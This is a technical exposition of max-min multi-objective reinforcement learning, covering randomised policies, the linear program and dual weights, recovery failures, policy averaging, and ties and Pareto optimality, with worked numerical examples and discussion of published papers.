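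*Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients* (Main and Randour, 2025) gives a more everyday case. A commuter can cycle to work or wait for a train that a strike will probably delay. The commuter wants a probability above 90% of arriving within 40 units of time, and an average journey of fewer than 27. No deterministic plan achieves both, but choosing at random between always waiting for the train and trying the train twice before cycling does. Main and Randour prove that, in a very broad class of problems, an agent can exactly match any policy's expected returns on K objectives by choosing at random among at most K + 1 deterministic policies at the start and then keeping to its choice. For the four roads at the junction, that means at most five policies, though each may need memory.

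That result applies only to expected returns. An agent that picks a deterministic policy at random once, at the start, can match the average returns of a policy that randomises at every step, yet produce very different runs. This is why the two coin policies have the same return vector but expected minimums of 0 and 12.2. Main and Randour note that to match the runs as well, the agent would have to draw from an uncountable collection of deterministic policies.

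The expected minimum has the opposite requirements: the agent may need memory, but it never needs to randomise. The expected minimum is an ordinary average of one score per run, so at least one of the deterministic policies mixed by a randomised policy does as well as the mixture or better. In the one-state example, an agent could track the discounted rewards it has received for each objective and always play the action that helps whichever objective is behind. With γ = 0.9, the remaining rewards are always large enough to close the gap, so both returns equal exactly 15 in every run, and the policy is optimal by both measures.

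Mutti and colleagues found the same pattern in an experiment where an agent had six steps to visit three states as evenly as possible. The best policy for a single run was deterministic and used memory, and it visited the states evenly every time. The policy that was best on average over infinitely many runs chose at random in all three states, and some of its runs were uneven.

When the agent's past rewards depend on chance, counting the steps is no longer enough, and the agent has to remember the amounts it received. Roijers and colleagues describe an agent that reaches the same state with past rewards of either (5, 0) or (3, 3), and then chooses between a reward of (4, 4) and a reward of (0, 5). We assume that the two histories are equally likely and ignore discounting.

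| Choice in the shared state | Totals after (5, 0) | Totals after (3, 3) | Lowest expected return | Expected minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always (4, 4) | (9, 4) | (7, 7) | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| A fair coin each time | (9, 4) or (5, 5) | (7, 7) or (3, 8) | 6 | 4.75 |
| (0, 5) after (5, 0), and (4, 4) after (3, 3) | (5, 5) | (7, 7) | 6 | 6 |

Roijers and colleagues use the example to argue that a policy that uses past rewards can beat every policy that does not. This is true for the expected minimum, where no policy without memory does better than 5.5. But for the lowest expected return, the coin-flip policy reaches 6 without memory, and no policy can do better.

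The same distinction affects the intuition Skalse and Abate give for their theorem. They observe that some stationary policy always maximises the return under a Markovian reward, whereas a max-min agent may need a non-stationary one. If one action helps the first objective and another helps the second, the right choice may depend on how much each objective has already received. This is true of an agent that maximises the expected minimum, or of one that is not allowed to randomise. But Skalse and Abate define the max-min rule by expected returns, and in their example an agent can satisfy that rule by choosing between the actions with a fair coin, which requires no memory. The theorem still holds, since its proof does not use this intuition. A Markovian reward cannot express the max-min rule because, under that rule, mixing two policies can do better than following either one.

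### Could a reward with memory do better?

The theorem concerns rewards without memory. A reward that depends on the past can express the expected minimum, at least when a run has a fixed length. Mutti and colleagues enlarge the state to record everything that has happened so far. The agent receives nothing until the last step, when its reward is the score of the whole run. This is an ordinary reward in an ordinary Markov decision process, but the number of states grows exponentially with the length of the run. Peng and colleagues prove that the agent needs only the current state of the original process, the total earned so far on each objective, and the number of steps left. Learning methods for the expected minimum build on this result.

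Even a reward that depends on the whole history of a run cannot express the minimum of expected returns. Suppose a designer could score every possible run, based on anything that happens in it, so that the expected score ranked policies by their lowest expected return. The run in which the agent plays a₁ for ever would need the same score as the run in which it plays a₂ for ever, because both policies have a lowest return of 0. An agent that tosses a coin once at the start to choose between these runs would then have that same expected score. But its lowest expected return is 15, so it should rank higher. The score cannot reflect this because it depends only on the run that occurs, while the lowest expected return depends on the probabilities of both runs.

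Subramani and colleagues prove a related result. Suppose a designer wants a particular run to occur with a probability of at least a half, but doesn't care how far above a half it goes. No score for individual runs can express that goal, because any score that makes the run worth pursuing also makes it worth making certain.

### A plan that the agent abandons on arrival

Most reinforcement learning algorithms estimate how good each action is in each state, counting the rewards that will follow, and then choose the best action for each state. This works for a single reward because the best plan for the whole problem consists of the best plans for its parts. If the agent reaches state A, its best action there doesn't depend on what it would have done had it reached state B instead.

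The max-min rule lacks this property. Suppose a fair lottery takes the agent to state A or state B, where it makes one choice and the run ends. In A it can take (4, 0) or (1, 1), and in B it can take (0, 4) or (1, 1). Before the lottery, the best plan is to take (4, 0) in A and (0, 4) in B. Each objective then has an even chance of 4, so the expected returns are (2, 2) and the lowest is 2. No plan can do better, because the two returns never add up to more than 4. Taking (1, 1) in both states gives expected returns of (1, 1), which is worse for both objectives.

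Suppose the agent arrives in A and applies the max-min rule again. The lottery is over, so (4, 0) has a minimum of 0 and (1, 1) has a minimum of 1. Mixing the two does not help, because any chance of taking (4, 0) lowers the second return. The agent therefore takes (1, 1), and it would do the same in B. Reapplying the rule on arrival leads it to the plan it rejected at the start, and both objectives lose half of their expected return. Economists call this *time inconsistency*, meaning that a plan that was best when the agent made it no longer looks best when it is time to carry it out.

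The right choice in A even depends on how likely the agent was to end up in B, although that probability changes nothing about A itself. If the lottery leads to A three times out of four, always taking (4, 0) in A and (0, 4) in B gives expected returns of (3, 1). The best plan still takes (0, 4) in B, but takes (4, 0) in A only a third of the time and (1, 1) otherwise, which gives (1.5, 1.5). Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2025), in *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments*, identify this as a basic obstacle for Q-learning, a standard algorithm that picks actions by their estimated value in the current state. To choose correctly, the agent must know what it would have received in other possible runs and how probable those runs were. Adding a record of past rewards to the state does not supply that information, because the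 record covers only the current run.

An agent that maximises the expected minimum would take (1, 1) in both states, since that gives it a minimum of 1 in every run instead of 0. It would also stand by this choice on arrival. It stays consistent in longer problems too, as long as it remembers its earnings. Peng and colleagues show what happens if it forgets. Suppose it has already earned (0, 10) and can now earn either (1, 1) or (10, 0). If it looks only at the future, (1, 1) seems better, but the final totals would be (1, 11) instead of (10, 10). (They use the product of the returns, and the minimum gives the same answer.)

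If the lottery takes place every day, the agent is making a mistake when it changes its mind in state A and switches to (1, 1), because the second objective's gains in B would make up for its losses in A. If the lottery takes place only once and the objectives stand for two people, the second person has a complaint, because the plan gives them nothing and its only justification is a prize that the lottery has already ruled out. Decision theorists have a standard set of axioms for rational choice under uncertainty, which people satisfy only if they rank lotteries by the expected value of some score. The minimum of expected returns violates these axioms, and Subramani and colleagues raise the question of whether the axioms are too strict or the rule is unreasonable. The lottery counts against the rule if the agent is free to reconsider, because its later choices then defeat its own plan. The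 hospital's coin toss counts against the axioms, because under any fixed score for outcomes, the toss cannot be better than both of its possible results.

An agent can avoid the inconsistency by committing in advance. Before the lottery, the adversary does best to give each objective a weight of one half. If the agent keeps those weights, (4, 0) scores 2 in state A and (1, 1) scores 1, so it takes the 4, and the same holds in B. The agent changes its choice only if the adversary may choose new weights after the lottery. In A, the adversary would then put all the weight on the second objective, so (4, 0) would score 0.

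## How is a max-min policy computed, and why do the optimal weights not identify it?

In the lottery example, an agent that kept a weight of one half on each objective carried out the best max-min plan. But the right weights do not always lead to the right policy. Park and colleagues show how to compute such weights exactly, and also show that an agent using them may follow a policy that leaves one objective with nothing. A designer therefore cannot rely on finding the weights, combining the K rewards into one and leaving the rest to ordinary reinforcement learning.

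### A linear program for the policy

A policy's returns depend on its action probabilities in a complicated way, because what the agent does in one state changes how often it visits the others. But each return is linear in the occupancy measure d(s,a), so Park and colleagues look for the best occupancy measure first and then derive the policy from it.

The occupancies have to fit together, since the agent can act in a state only when it is there. For every state s′, they must satisfy the *flow constraint*

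Σ d(s′,a′) = μ(s′) + γ·Σ P(s′|s,a)·d(s,a),

where the sum on the left runs over actions a′ and the sum on the right over all states s and actions a. The left side is the discounted expected number of visits to s′. On the right, μ(s′) is the probability that a run starts in s′, and P(s′|s,a) is the probability that action a in state s leads there. An arrival comes one step after the action that caused it, so it counts γ times as much. In the one-state example, with γ = 0.9, the three occupancies must add up to 1 plus 0.9 times their own total, which makes the total 10.

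Any non-negative numbers that satisfy the flow constraints belong to some policy. That policy takes action a in state s with probability

π(a|s) = d(s,a) / Σ d(s,a′).

Occupancies of 5, 5 and 0 for the three actions therefore describe the fair coin.

The minimum of the returns is still not a linear function of the occupancies. Park and colleagues deal with this by adding one more variable, c, and solving the following problem:

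maximise c, subject to Σ d(s,a)·rₖ(s,a) ≥ c for every objective k, the flow constraint for every state, and d(s,a) ≥ 0.

Since c cannot exceed any of the K returns, the highest c that a policy allows is its lowest return. The objective and constraints are now all linear, so the problem is a *linear program*, which standard software can solve even with many thousands of variables.

In the one-state example, the occupancies d₁, d₂ and d₃ of the three actions add up to 10, and the constraints on the returns are 3d₁ + d₃ ≥ c and 3d₂ + d₃ ≥ c. Adding the constraints gives 30 − d₃ ≥ 2c, so c is at most 15. It reaches 15 only if d₃ = 0 and both returns are exactly 15, which requires d₁ = d₂ = 5.

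Linear programming theory also limits how much randomness an agent needs. Some optimal solution lies at a corner of the region the constraints allow, and counting the constraints shows that the policy at such a corner randomises in at most K − 1 states, where K is the number of objectives. An agent with four objectives can therefore act deterministically in all but at most three states.

### The dual program and its weights

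To write down this program, the designer must know every reward and transition probability, but an agent that learns by trial and error knows neither. The program also has one variable for each state-action pair, and a realistic problem has far too many pairs. Even if each of the 37 numbers that describe the traffic junction could take only two values, there would be up to 137 billion states.

Park and colleagues therefore turn to the *dual*, a second linear program that approaches the same value from above. Its variables are a weight vector w and a number v(s) for every state:

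minimise Σ μ(s)·v(s), subject to v(s) ≥ Σ wₖ·rₖ(s,a) + γ·Σ P(s′|s,a)·v(s′) for every state s and action a.

The constraints, called Bellman inequalities, require v(s) to be at least the weighted reward for each action plus the discounted value of wherever that action leads. This makes v(s) an upper limit on the weighted return an agent can earn from s onwards.

Any w and v that satisfy these constraints give an upper limit on the max-min value. For every policy π with occupancy measure d,

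min over k of Jₖ(π) ≤ Σ wₖ·Jₖ(π) ≤ Σ μ(s)·v(s).

The first inequality holds for any weighted average. The second follows from multiplying each Bellman inequality by d(s,a) and summing, because the flow constraints then cancel all the v terms except the values of the starting states.

The dual program finds the lowest such limit. For linear programs, a theorem called *strong duality* guarantees that this limit equals the highest value of c, so minimising over weights gives the correct max-min value.

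The dual is useful for learning because it splits into two familiar tasks. The first is to find the best v for fixed weights, which is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the weighted reward, so an agent can learn v from experience. The second is to search for the K weights.

### The shape of L(w)

L(w) is the highest weighted return that any policy can earn with weights w. Park and colleagues prove that minimising L(w) over the weights is equivalent to solving the dual program, and that L is convex and piecewise linear, which both help the search. Because L is convex, an algorithm that keeps moving downhill cannot get stuck in a dip above the minimum. Piecewise linear means that the graph of L consists of flat pieces joined at kinks.

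Both properties have a simple explanation. A single policy's weighted return, Σ wₖ·Jₖ(π), is a linear function of the weights. L(w) is the highest of these linear functions at each point, and the highest of several straight lines can only bend upwards. For any fixed weights, some stationary deterministic policy is best, so one line for each such policy is enough. With 10 states and 4 actions there are 4¹⁰ of them, or about a million, and L has at most that many pieces. (Park and colleagues prove convexity differently, by showing that every round of a standard algorithm called value iteration preserves it.)

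In the one-state example, let w be the weight on the first objective and 1 − w the weight on the second. Always playing a₁ gives a weighted return of 30w, always playing a₂ gives 30(1 − w), and always playing a₃ gives 10 for every w. L(w) is the largest of these three returns.

| w | Always a₁ | Always a₂ | Always a₃ | L(w) | Greedy action | Lowest return if the agent always takes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
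| 0.30 | 9 | 21 | 10 | 21 | a₂ | 0 |
| 0.49 | 14.7 | 15.3 | 10 | 15.3 | a₂ | 0 |
| 0.50 | 15 | 15 | 10 | 15 | a₁ or a₂ | 0 |
| 0.51 | 15.3 | 14.7 | 10 | 15.3 | a₁ | 0 |
| 0.70 | 21 | 9 | 10 | 21 | a₁ | 0 |

L is lowest at w = 1/2, where it equals 15. The dual program therefore gives the same value as the program for the policy.

### The right value and the wrong policy

Once a reinforcement learning problem is solved, the usual policy takes the action with the highest estimated value in each state. At w = 1/2, a₁ is worth 1.5 + 0.9 × 15 = 15, a₂ is also worth 15, and a₃ is worth 14.5. A greedy agent may therefore always play a₁ or always play a₂. Either way, its weighted return is 15 and its lowest return on any objective is 0.

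Knowing the optimal weights is not enough to recover a max-min policy, because a policy that is greedy for those weights need not be max-min optimal. Park and colleagues introduce the example by writing that the greedy policy "attains the max-min value", which is true only of its weighted return. They then say that it is not necessarily a max-min policy.

The two inequalities behind the dual explain what is missing. A policy reaches the max-min value only if both inequalities become equalities at the optimal weights, which gives two conditions:

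- *Greediness*: the agent takes only actions with the highest weighted value.
- *Balance*: every objective with a positive weight has the lowest return.

A policy is max-min optimal exactly when it meets both conditions. A greedy policy meets the greediness condition but can fail the balance condition. For example, always playing a₁ earns (30, 0), which fails the balance condition because the first objective has a weight of one half but a return far above the lowest.

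The kink in L shows the same problem. With two objectives, the slope of a policy's line is J₁ − J₂, the rate at which its weighted return rises with w. If L were smooth at its lowest point, its slope there would be zero, and the greedy policy would have equal returns. But L has a slope of −30 just below w = 1/2, where a₂ is best, and +30 just above it, where a₁ is best. No deterministic policy has both a slope of zero and a weighted return of 15, but the fair coin does, because it averages the slopes of a₁ and a₂.

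More precise weights do not help. With weights of 0.49 and 0.51, the agent has a single best action but should not always play it. At exactly 0.5, a₁, a₂ and every mixture of them have the same weighted reward, so the weights do not determine how often the agent should play each action.

Breaking ties at random works here only because the best mixture plays a₁ and a₂ equally often. It fails if the designer doubles the first reward. The optimal weights are then 1/3 and 2/3, and a₁ and a₂ again have equal weighted values. An agent that chooses between them with a fair coin earns (30, 15), while one that plays a₁ a third of the time and a₂ otherwise earns (20, 20).

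In the lottery example, the greedy agent did well because L has no kink at w = 1/2. L equals 2 for every w between 1/4 and 3/4, and a single deterministic plan returns 2 on both objectives. The weight w = 1/4 is also optimal, but L has a kink there. At that weight, (4, 0) and (1, 1) have the same weighted value in state A, so a greedy agent might take (1, 1) in A and (0, 4) in B, for expected returns of (0.5, 2.5).

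In the one-state example, the max-min rule gives a definite answer, which the greedy step then loses. The linear program has exactly one solution, with occupancies of 5, 5 and 0, and among stationary policies only the fair coin produces them. (The agent that tosses its coin once, at the start, has the same expected occupancies, so it corresponds to the same solution.)

### How often does this happen?

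Recovering a max-min policy from the optimal weights can fail whenever randomising raises the max-min value above what any deterministic policy achieves. This is because some deterministic policy is greedy for any weights, including the optimal ones, but no deterministic policy is max-min optimal in these problems.

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, make the same argument about agents that maximise one reward while keeping others above set minimums. In their example, an agent patrols three places, R₀, R₁ and R₂. From R₀ it must move to R₁ or R₂, and from either of those it can stay or return to R₀. It must spend at least a third of its time in each of R₁ and R₂, and as much of the rest as possible in R₀. One solution is to flip a fair coin between the two available moves at every step, which gives each place a third of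 the agent's time.

The usual method adds the requirements to the main reward, each scaled by a multiplier that acts as a weight. If the multiplier for R₁ is above 1 and the larger of the two, the agent does best to stay in R₁ for ever. If both are below 1, it does best to return to R₀ as often as it can, which is half the time. The optimal multipliers are both exactly 1. The agent then earns the same reward in every place, so every policy is optimal for the combined reward, including staying in R₁ for ever. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the policies that solve the original problem are always among those that are best for the optimal multipliers, but in this example that rules out no policies.

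The patrol is also a max-min problem if each objective is the share of time spent in one of the three places. The shares add up to one, so the max-min value is a third. The optimal weights are a third each, and with these weights every policy has the same weighted score.

Recovering a max-min policy from the optimal weights can fail even when a deterministic policy is max-min optimal. In the four-room maze, where collecting everything earns returns of (1, 3), the optimal weights are (1, 0). These weights give no reward for items of the second type, so an agent that collects only the item of the first type is greedy for the weights. But it earns returns of (1, 0), so its lowest return is 0 instead of 1.

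### What the papers mean by "indeterminacy"

Park and colleagues call their one-state case "an example of indeterminacy". They correctly explain that the solution of the original problem cannot be recovered from the solution of the dual, because the optimal occupancy measure does not appear explicitly in the optimal w and v.

Byeon and colleagues shorten the claim, writing that max-min reinforcement learning itself "may yield the indeterminacy of its solution" and citing Park and colleagues. No policies tie for the optimum in the cited example, though a reader could easily take this wording to mean that several do. Such ties do occur in other problems. In an appendix, Byeon and colleagues also use "indeterminacy" to mean that some problems have no max-min optimal policy that is both stationary and deterministic.

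The one-state example and the maze show that these meanings come apart.

| Claim | One-state example | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| A policy that is greedy for the optimal weights can fail to be max-min optimal | True | True |
| No stationary deterministic policy is max-min optimal | True | False |
| Policies with different return vectors tie for the optimum | False | True |

If the problem is a recovery failure, the designer needs a better way of computing the policy. If only randomised policies are optimal, the designer has to accept randomness or a lower minimum. If policies tie, the designer needs a further rule about what the agent should prefer, which computation cannot supply. Both groups of researchers respond to indeterminacy by adding an entropy bonus, which changes the problem as well as the method of solving it. A designer who only wants to repair the recovery failure has three options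 that do not change the problem.

### Solve for the policy or check for a saddle point

If the rewards and transition probabilities are known and the problem is small enough, the designer can solve the original linear program. The solution is an occupancy measure, which gives the action probabilities directly. Linear programming software usually returns the dual weights as well, so the designer doesn't have to solve the dual program separately to get them.

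Another option is to look for a *saddle point*, which is a policy and a weight vector that are best responses to each other. The policy must be greedy for the weights, and no other weights may give that policy a lower score. In the one-state example, the fair coin and equal weights form a saddle point. Always playing a₁ does not form one with equal weights, because the adversary could lower that policy's score by changing the weights.

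Byeon and colleagues prove that the policy in a saddle point solves the max-min problem with an entropy bonus. This also holds without the bonus. At a saddle point, the policy's weighted return equals its lowest return, and no other policy has a higher weighted return under the same weights. Since any policy's lowest return is at most its weighted return, no other policy has a higher lowest return.

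Byeon and colleagues measure how far a policy and a weight vector are from a saddle point by the *Nash gap*, which adds up what each player could gain by changing its choice. For policy π and weights w, the sum simplifies to

L(w) − min over k of Jₖ(π).

With equal weights, the gap is 15 for always playing a₁ and 0 for the fair coin. The gap is a useful check because the policy's lowest return is at most this far below the max-min value. A designer who looked only at L(w) would see the correct value of 15 in both cases.

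If the designer has the optimal weights, finding the rest of the saddle point is a smaller problem. The designer can discard the non-greedy actions and mix the rest so that they satisfy the balance condition. In the example, this means solving 30p = 30(1 − p) for the probability p of playing a₁. This method can fail when the agent has learned its values from experience. Estimates of 15.02 for a₁ and 14.97 for a₂ could reflect a tie or a real difference, and if the actions are tied, discarding a₂ would repeat the original error.

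### Mix the policies met during learning

An algorithm that searches for the best weights computes a greedy policy in every round. The average of these policies can be max-min optimal even if none of them is. Suppose the agent in the one-state example starts with weights of (0.6, 0.4) and uses the gradient step described earlier, with a step size of 0.01.

| Round | Weights | Greedy action | Lowest return of this policy | Lowest return of the average so far |
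|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.60, 0.40) | a₁ | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | (0.45, 0.55) | a₂ | 0 | 15 |
| 3 | (0.60, 0.40) | a₁ | 0 | 10 |
| 4 | (0.45, 0.55) | a₂ | 0 | 15 |
| 5 | (0.60, 0.40) | a₁ | 0 | 12 |

The weights keep jumping back and forth and never reach one half. Each individual policy has a lowest return of 0, but the average of all the policies has a lowest return of 14.85 after 101 rounds, and this value approaches 15 as the rounds continue. Researchers call this average-iterate convergence, as opposed to last-iterate convergence, where the latest policy itself approaches the optimum.

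*Regret* explains why averaging works. It is the difference between the total score under the weights that the algorithm used and the total score under the best fixed weights, chosen with hindsight. In every round, the greedy policy earns L(w), which is at least the max-min value. So the average score over T rounds is also at least the max-min value. With hindsight, the best fixed weights would have been those that put everything on the objective with the lowest average return. Therefore

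lowest average return ≥ max-min value − regret/T.

If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the last term shrinks to zero. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this argument to show that the averages converge to a saddle point.

Both the difficulty and the remedy are well known in optimisation theory. *Primal Recovery from Consensus-Based Dual Decomposition for Distributed Convex Optimization* (2015) also traces the difficulty to the dual function, which usually has a kink at its optimum, so the solution is not a trivial combination of the extreme solutions that the subproblems return. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the mathematician Yurii Nesterov's work, points out that averaging requires no further optimisation, because the algorithm has already computed the solutions to be averaged.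 Convergence can be slow, though. *Two-stage stochastic algorithm for solving large-scale (non)-convex separable optimization problems* (2026) cites a guarantee in which the error after k rounds is proportional to 1/√k, so halving the error takes four times as many rounds.

In problems with more than one state, averaging policies' action probabilities in each state can give a worse max-min result than following each policy in a share of the runs. Suppose an agent starts in state X, where it can stop and earn (0, 4) or continue to state Y. In Y it can take (4, 0) or (0, 4), and then the run ends. With equal weights, every action is greedy. Let one policy continue and take (4, 0), and let another stop in X, though it would take (0, 4) if it ever reached Y. Following each policy in half of the runs gives expected returns of (2, 2), the best possible max-min result. If the designer instead averages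 their action probabilities in each state, the agent continues half the time and takes (4, 0) in half of those cases, so its expected returns are (1, 3).

Averaging the occupancy measures avoids the error. Only one of the two policies reaches Y, so the averaged occupancies in Y are all for (4, 0), and the resulting policy always takes (4, 0) there. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, use this kind of average for an agent that must also respect safety limits throughout training. They combine the objectives with a smoothed Tchebycheff rule and prove that the averaged policy's shortfall from the optimum shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T episodes.

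Averaging is harder with large neural networks, because averaging two networks' parameters does not generally average their behaviour, and an occupancy measure over billions of states is too large to write down. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues note that storing every network from training instead is impractical. Even with a few stored networks, an agent that picks one at random for each run has good expected returns but may neglect an objective in every run, like the agent that tosses its coin only once.

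Calvo-Fullana and colleagues avoid storing the policies by letting the multipliers keep changing after training. They train one network that takes the current multipliers as an extra input and learns the best policy for each setting of the multipliers. As the agent runs, any requirement that falls behind gains weight, and the agent switches to a policy that serves it. In the three-place patrol, the agent's probability of staying in R₁ jumped between 0 and 1, but it spent a third of its time there overall. In a larger test, an agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions of a square. It met all four requirements in each of 100 runs of 200,000 steps.

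The changing multipliers track how far each objective has fallen short. The guarantee covers averages over a very long run, in which a few early steps make no difference. With discounting, early steps do matter, so alternating between a₁ and a₂ reaches a lowest return of only 14.2.

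## When do several policies tie for the max-min optimum?

Solving the linear program exactly avoids the recovery failure, but the program may have more than one solution. Several policies are then max-min optimal, and a better algorithm would not settle which one to use. Some of these ties matter a great deal, because one of the tied policies gives an objective a far lower expected return than it could have had without lowering the others' returns. In other ties, the policies do not differ in expected return on any objective.

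### Return vectors with the same minimum

Suppose an agent has one state and two actions, with rewards (1, 1) and (1, 2), and the discount factor γ is 0.9. If it takes the second action with probability q, its return vector is (10, 10 + 10q). The lowest return is 10 for any q, so every policy is max-min optimal. But always taking the second action returns (10, 20), which Pareto-dominates the return of every other policy. The tie would remain even if the second action's reward were (1, 1000).

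In this example the agent cannot affect the first return. Ties also occur when the agent controls both returns, as in the four-room maze with one item of the first type and three of the second. If we ignore discounting and give the agent enough time, it can collect each item with any probability, so the achievable region is a rectangle with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 3). Every point on the line from (1, 1) to (1, 3) has a minimum of 1, the highest achievable, but only (1, 3) is Pareto optimal.

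A plot of two returns shows when policies tie. The vectors with a minimum of c form an L, with its corner at (c, c) and its arms pointing up and to the right. Maximising the minimum means pushing the L outwards as far as it can go while still touching the achievable region. In the earlier example with actions worth (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1), the L touches the region's sloping edge at a single point, (15, 15). The maze's region has a vertical edge instead, and the upright arm of the L lies along it from (1, 1) to (1, 3), so all the points on that stretch tie.

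Discounting changes which policies tie. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the agent can reach the item of the first type after 10 steps, then three items of the second type after 20, 22 and 24 steps. Its first return is 0.90. Collecting one item of the second type gives a second return of only 0.82, so the agent has to collect two to keep the minimum at 0.90. A third still adds nothing to the score.

With two objectives, if the agent may randomise, one of the tied vectors is always at least as good as the rest on both. If one optimal vector exceeded the max-min value on the first objective and another exceeded it on the second, choosing between their policies by coin toss would raise both expected returns above that value, so neither policy would be optimal. All the tied vectors therefore have the same return on one objective and differ only on the other.

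With three objectives, rejecting wasteful policies may not break the tie. If two actions are worth (1, 3, 2) and (1, 2, 3), every policy has a lowest return of 10 and neither action dominates the other, so the gains can still be divided in different ways between the second and third objectives. One rule for such cases is leximin, which breaks ties by comparing the second-lowest returns. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) recommends it for choosing among predictors that serve their worst-off group equally well.

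### A weaker guarantee than Pareto optimality

*A Geometric Approach to Multi-Criterion Reinforcement Learning* (Mannor and Shimkin, 2004) describes Pareto optimal solutions as "essentially non-unique". Researchers often combine the objectives into one number to single out a solution. If that number is the minimum, several policies can still tie for the highest value, and some of them may not be Pareto optimal.

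Max-min optimality does guarantee *weak Pareto optimality*. Qiu and colleagues call a policy weakly Pareto optimal if no other policy has a higher return on every objective. Any max-min optimal policy meets this condition, because a policy with a higher return on every objective would also have a higher minimum. In the example with (1, 1) and (1, 2), always taking the first action is weakly Pareto optimal, since no policy improves the first return.

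The guarantee is also weak because it covers policies that are not max-min optimal. In an example from Qiu and colleagues, the agent must pick one of five actions and stick to it. Two of them are worth (0.8, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.7), and both are weakly Pareto optimal because no action gives more than 0.8 on the first objective. The second is the max-min optimum, with a minimum of 0.7. If we divide the first reward by eight, the two become (0.1, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.7), and they tie with a minimum of 0.1. Changing the units can therefore create a tie as well as move the optimum.

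A policy that maximizes the minimum objective is not always Pareto optimal. Byeon and colleagues use the minimum as their utility function but write, citing the survey by Roijers and colleagues, that a policy that is optimal for a non-decreasing utility function is also Pareto optimal.

In their survey, Roijers and colleagues call a scalarisation *strictly* monotonically increasing if its value rises whenever one return rises and no other falls. It is monotonically increasing if its value never falls in that case. They illustrate the difference with a function that gives every policy a score of 0. This function never decreases, but it makes every policy optimal, including the dominated ones. The minimum is a less extreme example, since it stays at 10 when the return vector improves from (10, 10) to (10, 20).

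The condition that the utility function be strictly increasing is easy to miss. Hayes and colleagues leave out the word "strictly" when they identify the Pareto front with the policies that are optimal for some monotonically increasing utility function. Roijers and colleagues say it is hard to think of a function that is not strictly increasing without a "highly unnatural" notion of reward, but later in the same survey they use the minimum, which is not strictly increasing, as an example. Park and colleagues avoid the mistake in their general description of scalarisation by requiring Pareto optimality separately, but the max-min problem they then solve does not include that requirement.

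If the scalarisation is strictly increasing, every optimal policy is Pareto optimal. If it is only non-decreasing, at least one optimal policy is. The second claim follows because Qiu and colleagues prove that every policy that is not Pareto optimal is dominated by one that is. If the dominated policy is optimal, the dominating policy is too, since its score cannot be lower. In the maze, the agent can switch from (1, 1) to (1, 3) without lowering its max-min score, but the score gives it no reason to switch.

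Siddique and colleagues include the stricter property in their definition of fairness. Their *efficiency* condition requires a return vector to score higher than any vector it dominates. The minimum does not meet this condition, so it is not a fair rule by their definition, even though it depends only on the worst-off objective.

### Different policies with the same return vector

Policies can also tie because they have identical return vectors. This is familiar from ordinary reinforcement learning, where, as Hayes and colleagues note, there is one optimal value but many policies may attain it.

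The simplest cause is a duplicate action. If the example with (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) had a second copy of a₁, an optimal agent could divide its plays of a₁ between the copies in any proportion. Another is a state the agent never reaches. The formula for turning occupancies into action probabilities divides zero by zero there, so the linear program does not determine what the agent should do. This is harmless as long as the model is right, but if a faulty sensor or an unforeseen event takes the agent to such a state, it could do anything there.

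Policies can also tie when they distribute the same actions differently among the states the agent does visit. Suppose the agent can play a₁ or a₂ in two states, morning and evening, and each state accounts for half of the discounted time. It can play a₁ every morning and a₂ every evening, do the reverse, or toss a fair coin each time. All three policies return (15, 15). If the objectives are two roads, the designer's choice among these policies still matters to a driver who travels only in the morning.

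Finally, a fixed schedule can match a random mix. In the one-state example, the agent that always helps whichever objective is behind, and so returns exactly (15, 15), starts with

a₁, a₂, a₂, a₁, a₂, a₁, a₁, a₂.

After these eight steps the discounted totals are already 8.55 and 8.53. A schedule can make the returns equal only if γ is at least 1/2. With a smaller γ, the first action gives one objective 3, and all the later steps together are worth less than 3 to the other. The fair coin makes the returns equal for any γ.

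Even more policies tie when the designer cares about the average reward over an unlimited run, because no finite number of steps affects that average. Mannor and Shimkin describe a controller that uses a heater and a cooler to keep the long-run average temperature within a range. It turns on the cooler when the average so far is above the range and the heater when it is below. While the average is inside the range, the controller can follow any reasonable rule.

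Researchers usually treat policies with identical return vectors as interchangeable. Roijers and colleagues define a *coverage set* as a collection of policies that contains an optimal one for every setting of the designer's preferences, and it needs only one policy for each return vector. Keeping only one is safe if the designer cares only about expected returns. But the two coin policies and the schedule above all have expected returns of (15, 15), while their expected minimums range from 0 to 15. A designer who keeps just one may discard the policy that does well on both objectives in every run.

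### Ties between weights

The optimal weights may not be unique either. Weights can tie when return vectors do not, and vice versa.

| Example | Optimal weights | Optimal return vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Actions (3, 0), (0, 3), (1, 1) | (1/2, 1/2) | (15, 15) |
| Fair lottery between states A and B | (w, 1 − w) for any w from 1/4 to 3/4 | (2, 2) |
| Actions (1, 1), (1, 2) | (1, 0) | All from (10, 10) to (10, 20) |
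| Actions (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 2) | (w, 1 − w, 0) for any w from 0 to 1 | All from (10, 10, 10) to (10, 10, 20) |

With two objectives, each weight vector corresponds to the slope of a straight line that touches the achievable region from outside. In the lottery example, (2, 2) is a sharp corner of the region, so the line can tilt and still touch that point, and a range of weights is optimal. In the first example, (15, 15) lies in the middle of a straight edge, so the line must run along that edge, and only one weight vector is optimal.

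The last example uses the same reward for its first and second objectives, so the weight on that reward can be split between them in any way. A designer should therefore be careful about reading the weights as a measure of how much each objective matters. If two lanes at a junction always have the same waiting time, one training run might put all the weight on the left lane and another all of it on the right, and both could be correct.

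Byeon and colleagues point out that when several objectives share a policy's lowest return, the adversary can divide its weight among them in any proportion without changing that policy's score. For example, every weight vector gives the fair coin a score of 15, but only equal weights are optimal.

### When the return vector is unique

If some optimal weight vector gives every objective a positive weight, all max-min optimal policies have the same return vector, and all its entries are equal.

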